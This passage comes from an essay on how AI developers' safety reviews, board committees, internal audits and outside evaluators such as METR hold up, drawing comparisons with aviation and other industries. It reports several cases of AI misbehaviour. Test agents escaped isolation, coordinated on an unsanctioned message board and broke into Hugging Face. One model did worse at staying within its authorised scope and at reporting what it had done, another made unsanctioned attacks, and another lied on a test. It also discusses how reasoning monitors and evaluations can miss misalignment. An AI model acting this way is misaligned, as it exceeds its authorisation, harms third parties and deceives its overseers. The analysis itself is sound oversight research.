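FAA inspectors also had trouble getting data from United's safety management system, partly because the airline was reluctant to share it and partly because the inspectors did not know how to access it (AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*). The airline's reluctance points to the main objection to adversarial checking, which is that companies and their employees will stop volunteering information if they expect a regulator to use it against them.

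The objection is serious because inspectors see so little that no plausible number of surprise inspections could replace pilots' own reports. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows how it happened. Since the 1970s, American aviation has had a confidential reporting system for such cases, run by NASA so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which licenses them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

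Extending the inspection model shows when the two methods conflict. Suppose a company discovers a fault of its own. It can report the fault and lose r, or keep quiet and face an expected loss of p × d × F. With the earlier figures (p = 0.1, d = 0.5 and F = 20), the expected loss from keeping quiet is 1, so the company should report if r is less than 1. Without inspections, that expected loss is zero, and even a trivial penalty for reporting would deter the company. Inspections should therefore encourage reporting, provided the regulator treats faults that companies report much more gently than faults it discovers. If reporting brings the full penalty of 20, the company will keep quiet.

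Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a broader version of this argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and, if a company refuses to cooperate, escalates to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator able to shut a company down could rely mostly on persuasion, because both sides would know what might happen if persuasion failed. They also wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, so that a friendly relationship between regulator and company would not turn into capture.

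On this view, the objection applies to regulators who punish everything they find, but not to inspection in general. The view is less convincing where regulators are unlikely to use the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. A government is unlikely to ground a major airline for long, and the airline knows this. The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black also pointed out in 2008 that gradual escalation may be a bad idea when the risk is catastrophic, because the first failure could be the disaster. A regulator might then have to start near the top of the pyramid.

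The reply also treats a company as a single decision-maker weighing consequences. An engineer deciding whether to report a problem may worry more about her manager than about the regulator, and a company under inspection might press its staff to keep quiet even if disclosure would be better for it in the long run. Protecting employees who report problems is therefore a separate task from setting r.

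There is also no good evidence that cooperation works better. The US government's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety systems, and members have injury rates far below the average for their industries. But Levine told Congress that a company needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. He gave the example of 100 average companies that adopt the programme's methods, with no effect on safety. After two years, some would have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those could join. The members would then look safe and appear to have improved.

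### A surprise inspection of an AI developer

Surprise inspection of frontier AI developers is still mainly a proposal, and inspectors would need legal powers to carry it out. Evidence from other industries suggests that they should first check whatever a developer could fix in an afternoon, such as who has access to a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need to copy them. An administrator can remove people from the access list in minutes, so inspectors should ask who is on it at the time of the visit and compare the answer with the company's security policy.

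The inspector could do the same with monitoring. If a risk report relies on software that watches the company's AI agents for dangerous behaviour, she could check whether it was running that morning, which internal uses it covered, and how many of its alerts were unread. She could also ask to speak to the people who deal with the alerts, without their managers in the room.

Surprise matters less for evidence that lasts, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests or the date someone approved a release, as long as nobody can alter it without being detected. As with the nuclear mailbox, the developer could send the regulator a daily record, in this case a cryptographic hash of its test records. This is a short code that is computed from the records and changes if anyone edits them. The code would not reveal the records' contents, but an inspector who saw the records six months later could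 use it to confirm that they were unchanged. It would not show whether the records had been false from the start, so the inspector should also pick a few tests at random for independent engineers to repeat, as in Gujarat.

She would also need to look for models that the company had not declared. The company might have assessed the model it sells while its staff were using a more capable, unassessed one. She could compare the list of assessed models with records of what was running on the company's computers. A large training run would be difficult to leave out of those records because it uses so many chips for so long, but she could easily miss a small modification to an existing model.

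Much of this evidence is digital, so a remote inspection would miss less than it would in an aircraft hangar. But if an employee shared a screen and chose which records to open, the inspection would have the same weakness as at United. The inspector would need her own account so that she could run her own searches. The company could reasonably object that thieves would target such an account. She could then work from a computer on its premises.

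A two-day visit may not be long enough to understand systems that change every week, which is an argument for resident inspectors. They would learn where the records were and notice when a team stopped keeping them. But few people have the skills to do this, and the companies they inspected would be eager to hire them. A regulator would probably have to pay them far more than it pays other inspectors, and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

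## Do AI developers' own safety reviews bind them?

Surprise inspection is still only a proposal, and the people who decide whether a frontier model is safe to release mostly work for the company that built it. A company can publish a strict policy and still release whatever it likes, so the best evidence on whether safety reviews bind developers comes from cases where a review delayed or blocked a release.

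Under a safety framework, staff are supposed to evaluate a new model against the company's thresholds, add any safeguards it needs and get them approved before release. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. A model rated "High" needs its safeguards before release. The next level up is "Critical", which in cybersecurity means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has to stop developing a Critical model until suitable protections are in place.

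The developer controls all these steps. It can choose an easy test, decide afterwards that a threshold meant something else, or rewrite the framework. People who want to ship a product tend to find the convenient reading persuasive, so this can happen without dishonesty.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI also has a board committee that can overrule its staff. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, The Decoder listed its four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the committee's chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year. Senior managers were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay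 a release.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and the company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes Delaware's conditions. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair may not sit on the for-profit's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the information the directors get. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

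Few of the bodies described so far had this much power on paper to stop what they reviewed. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used that power to halt a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes the transcript.

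This testimony is better evidence than the charter, because a purely ceremonial committee would have delayed nothing. But in the quoted remarks, Kolter does not identify the models or explain what was wrong with them. His description would fit a two-day delay to finish paperwork as well as a two-month delay to fix a dangerous model. The testimony was also convenient for OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, although Kolter was under oath.

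There is less evidence that the committee has the access it needs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. If nobody did, the committee had little chance to stop the tests.

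The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the for-profit's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026 but had not named one by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which suggests he did not see the nonprofit as much of a check on it. The committee may see too little, as NASA's outside safety panel did despite being independent.

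### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's rules?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but applied the rating as a precaution. In the system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

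The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that some of the safeguards OpenAI's framework calls for were missing. According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for protections against a model rated High acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the protections only for models that also have long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks.

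OpenAI had no robust way to measure this kind of autonomy, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case. OpenAI's reading therefore made a safeguard depend on something the company could not properly test. OpenAI had assumed the worst when it faced similar uncertainty about cybersecurity, but it seems to have made the more convenient assumption about autonomy.

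Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Outsiders can rely only on the published words, though OpenAI presumably knows best what its drafters intended. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, partly because the insurer could have written it more clearly.

No independent body could settle the dispute before the model shipped. California's SB 53 allows penalties for breaking a published framework, but only after the fact. The Safety and Security Committee had the power to demand the protections whatever the framework meant, but it isn't known whether it considered doing so. OpenAI could at least have fixed the wording. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising in it to review it at least once a year.

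Clearer wording might not have been enough. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. The smoke readings in Gujarat also fell just below the legal limit, but a single score can't show that anybody was aiming to land there.

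A developer can also avoid a new evaluation by deciding that it has not built a new model. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had run further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects from the timing that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, but nobody outside Google could check.

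### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic openly removed a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy instead of reinterpreting it. Anthropic had committed to pause development if a model crossed a threshold and the company could not provide the required safeguards. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff found that a model was dangerous, the company might have to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

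Kaplan argues that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful companies take the lead. Karnofsky's argument is about honesty and fits the earlier model of self-reporting, in which a company is less likely to admit a fault when the consequences of admitting it are worse. A pause could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, so its evaluators would have had a strong reason to give a borderline model the benefit of the doubt.

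Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure on its evaluators by having outsiders make the measurements. In Gujarat, the regulator kept its pollution limits but got more accurate readings by changing who chose and paid the auditors. Outside measurement would not have satisfied Kaplan, though, because an honest outsider could still have forced Anthropic to stop alone.

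In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Its original commitment would have required it to show that its safeguards were adequate or pause. That commitment was no longer in force, so the finding could not stop anything by itself, and Anthropic could decide how to respond.

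The statement gives Karnofsky's argument a little support. Nine months after removing the automatic penalty, Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for firmer evidence. But the statement was in a document for investors, and companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything important. Anthropic's staff had all the access to its models they could want, but the policy no longer tied their findings to a decision to stop.

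Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI published a similar document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that it leaves out the duty to stop developing a Critical model and mostly covers models in use outside the company. A company could therefore comply fully with its legal document while breaking the stronger promises in its voluntary one.

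### Releases that OpenAI slowed or cancelled

OpenAI's reviews did lead it to restrict its own work later in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

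OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and restarted it on August 28. The new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

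OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began a staged release, starting with a limited set of organisations, and kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The review therefore slowed the model's release and restricted who could use it.

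The review's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI also cited as a reason for slowing down. Some critics thought the company had acted late. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, told Fortune (2026) in July that a model involved in the break-in seemed to have already met the Critical criteria.

The framework also set out no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI decided which safeguards would be enough while Astra was waiting for release. That standard may have been sensible, but nobody can show that Astra met one set in advance.

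On September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

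This decision would have been hard to fake, because it kept a valuable product off the market and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The loss was probably smaller than "cancelled" suggests, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due.

The system card lists the three kinds of capability that the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception is not among them, so OpenAI seems to have rejected GPT-6.1 under a standard that goes beyond its published thresholds. This is encouraging, because a review limited to the listed capabilities could miss a serious danger. But unless a company publishes such a standard in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the next model met it or the company lowered it.

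Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it, because a company has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market and its competitors may be less cautious. He also notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, made unsanctioned attacks in British government simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's reviewers had thus stopped one model for overstepping its instructions a few weeks after passing another with a related problem.

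In 2025, OpenAI had also delayed releasing a model with publicly downloadable weights so that it could run safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as quoted by Samaa TV. Delays are easiest to justify in cases like this, where the company can't correct a mistake after release.

In these cases management seems to have agreed with the reviewers, or at least to have announced the decision as its own. It isn't clear whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in the decision on GPT-6.1. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. That could mean OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse. The public record does not yet include a case in which an internal reviewer blocked a release that Altman wanted.

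### Could employees audit their employer?

Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that frontier AI developers should set up internal audit departments, as banks and listed companies do. Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work and report to its board, so the managers they check cannot easily suppress the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such a department might operate.

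They describe audits at three levels. A model audit checks whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can do. It gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and quickly goes out of date. An audit of the surrounding systems checks whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice. It costs less and stays useful for longer because these systems change more slowly than models. A governance audit is the cheapest and covers matters such as who can approve a release or override an objection.

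A systems audit might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Even an auditor who was not an expert in machine learning could have found this gap by comparing a list of the tests in progress with a list of the tests being monitored, but someone would still have had to decide that the gap was important.

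Audits would be difficult to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits. They suggest reviewing different things at different intervals and running some checks continuously.

The obvious objection is that employees cannot be trusted to check their employer, because their careers depend on the company and they may own shares that would lose value if it delayed a model. Schuett himself expected independence to be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. There is a precedent at Boeing, whose authorised representatives kept their concerns about MCAS inside the company.

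But the representatives worked under Boeing's managers, whereas a chief audit executive would report to the board. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an in-house executive with outside specialists. The executive could see confidential information that the company would not share with outsiders, and the specialists would have less to lose by disagreeing. This arrangement helps only if the board wants to hear bad news. A European Union code of practice requires signatories to make their boards, or equivalent bodies, responsible for assurance about risk management, but lets the companies decide who does the checking.

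At OpenAI, internal auditors would most naturally send their reports to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but has no known staff of its own. The auditors would have access to the company's records but couldn't halt anything themselves. If the committee also controlled the auditors' appointment, pay and dismissal, a manager would find it harder to punish them for an unwelcome finding.

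Before GPT-5.3-Codex shipped, such auditors could have warned the committee that the planned safeguards did not obviously match the framework. But they would have had no more authority than OpenAI's lawyers to interpret the framework, and the public would probably never have seen their report.

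## What can outside reviewers of AI developers see and change?

Internal auditors at an AI company could read almost any record, but the public would rarely see their findings. Outside reviewers can publish their findings but depend on the company for access. The best-documented example is METR, the nonprofit that proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published a series of reviews, mostly of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. In two cases, METR reviewed a report before and after Anthropic revised it, so outsiders can see some of METR's influence.

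Much of this work concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such a model might sabotage research meant to make later models safe.

### A wrong answer on a checklist

Anthropic wrote its first such report in 2025, as practice for duties it might take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

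METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the risk report's conclusion after more than two months of questions. METR's staff saw the full report alongside the version Anthropic planned to publish, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples from earlier tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of assumptions they wanted to rely on.

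One assumption was about the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. Monitors read these notes for signs of bad intentions, but the notes are weaker evidence if training has put pressure on what the model writes. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Without METR's question, Anthropic would probably have published a safety argument that relied on a mistaken belief about its own model, though nothing suggests that anybody lied.

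METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, a sensible check for the same reason as the back-checks in Gujarat. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

Anthropic redacted fairly little, mainly details of how it filters data, trains models and moves from one model generation to the next. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and thought the redactions were reasonable. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of the redacted evidence about how much more capable the newer models were. METR could not verify the underlying estimates of computing power.

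An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more issues than the difference between the totals. METR still thought that a model could have misaligned tendencies that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research. METR did not think any of these problems threatened the main conclusion.

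A count of issues can fall because the company fixed them or because it persuaded the reviewers to drop them, so a falling count alone doesn't show that the reviewers influenced the company. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the points it raised, which is probably true, but readers could not compare the drafts to check.

### Reviewing the same report twice

METR's next reviews were easier to check. Anthropic sent it a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated February 11, 2026, and a revised version on March 3. METR published a review of each and recommended that readers use the earlier one. This is good practice, because a reviewer who corrects a report before judging it makes the company's reasoning look better than it was.

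METR saw an unredacted version of the report, including five passages that METR (2026) lists as non-public evidence. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly disputed Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal misaligned behaviour. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which weakens an evaluation much as advance notice weakens an inspection.

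METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", but a few weeks of use is far weaker evidence about rare disasters than the Nimrod's flying record. A model that caused a catastrophe once every ten years on average would still have a more than 99% chance of getting through any given month without one. Those weeks are better evidence about what the model can do, because many people were trying it and none had demonstrated a dramatic new ability. METR did tell readers that it was relying on this evidence.

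The other two reviews were harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

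A single answer can change the result of a small survey, and even a unanimous result proves little. If a random sample of 20 employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to about 14% of the whole staff might still think it could, at the 95% confidence level. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, before it fully automated the work.

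Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but much of the evidence was unpublished, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR received some of this evidence through other collaborations. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument did not establish it. With an argument that weak, Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion even if it had been wrong, which is the problem with ceremonial oversight.

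The two pairs of reviews show that METR could get Anthropic to rewrite its arguments, but not that METR changed what Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, which was already on the market. METR agreed with the conclusions of both reports, so it gave Anthropic no reason to restrict the model.

### Four companies at once

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR assessed for itself whether AI agents could start operating inside a developer without permission, rather than commenting on a company's report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies had no right to approve what METR published, and METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

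These were better terms than METR had for its reviews of Anthropic's reports, because METR could choose which dangers to discuss instead of leaving that choice to the company writing the first draft. But with no company draft to correct, it is harder to trace what any of the four companies changed as a result. Participation was voluntary, and METR described the exercise as a pilot not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

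### Low risk, inadequate evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two months later, three METR staff gave their assessment of that part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

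The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

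The October verdict is reassuring because of the model's limited capabilities more than the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. It could stop holding when the company trains a more capable model, even if the safeguards get no worse, so anyone relying on it needs to track how capable new models are.

Whether this was effective oversight depends partly on who has to prove what. If Britain's nuclear regulator found a safety case "far from adequate", it could reject it, and the operator would have to improve the argument or change the plant. METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic had no duty to act on it.

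The review also came too late to affect Anthropic's decision to start using the models. It appeared on October 20, and Anthropic had the models by July 15. METR's earlier reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 also came after those models were released.

In METR's defence, it thought the risk was low, and forcing a company to withdraw models that are probably safe would be a severe response to a poor report. The review also gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic's version. The review was clearly more than a formality, because the reviewers' opinion depended on what they read and they were willing to say the evidence was bad. But there is no public sign so far that it changed how Anthropic uses its models, and apparently nobody had to act on it.

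### More access and less published evidence

In November METR published its most detailed study of a single company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

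They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

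This makes the October verdict less reassuring. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, and those capabilities would have become dangerous in two years at the old pace, they would become dangerous in one year at the new pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a safety report that sped up the whole industry would partly defeat its purpose, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

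In the 2025 pilot, METR saw less, but readers could check more of its reasoning. Now METR says much of the evidence readers can't see had several plausible interpretations, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against relying on this kind of trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same safety methods, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and the public could tell good evaluators from friendly ones. By contrast, Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep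 access and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The November assessment followed Anthropic's approach more closely than Cotra's.

METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level it used as an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

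Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a firm "no" where Anthropic's own staff had written something closer to "maybe". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

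Days after METR published this, Anthropic announced in its securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's work may have contributed, since its staff had been asking about the same issue for eleven weeks. But Anthropic attributed its decision to forecasts about future models, and nobody has published evidence of a link.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

METR has also investigated an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed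 mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, although the team did not publish its prompts or code.

In six days, METR was able to describe what the agents did but not establish why they did it. It wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after METR published, so it cannot have waited for a full investigation.

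The NTSB has a legal mandate to investigate aircraft accidents and can demand records, so it could read the Bedford jet's data recorder even if the operator objected. METR needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and could work only within the time and access OpenAI offered.

So far, accidents seem to have changed developers' behaviour more than reviews have. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in 2026. METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in its reviews, but those reviews are not known to have slowed anything.

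### Access that a company can withdraw

METR's terms have varied widely between reviews. For the 2025 pilot, it signed a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check its text for confidential information. Anthropic had a full veto in the October 2026 review, but nobody had one in the four-company study.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is a real improvement, but the November assessment shows that a company can still redact much of the evidence while leaving the conclusion intact.

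METR's funding is less of a worry than that of the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on fees from the plants they audited. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free tokens, the units used to measure model use, and used most of them for data analysis. METR says other developers have also given it tokens and access. Access may matter more than money here, because METR needs it to do this kind of work.

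Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

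Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, has no power to make a developer stop.

The argument that friendship compromises reviewers is weaker. An offshore inspector in Louisiana admitted that he would not write up his good friends, but METR has bluntly criticized Anthropic several times, once while Anthropic held a veto. Still, readers of a published review cannot tell which questions METR avoided for fear of losing access, and the public cannot know about reviews that a company refused to allow.

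Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Having several evaluators would make it easier to notice if one was too lenient, provided they sometimes examined the same thing. But if Anthropic chooses all the evaluators, it can stop inviting the strictest ones.

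### A risk report beside the Nimrod's safety case

A risk report is a kind of safety case because it uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) can therefore be checked for the faults that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases after the loss of the Nimrod.

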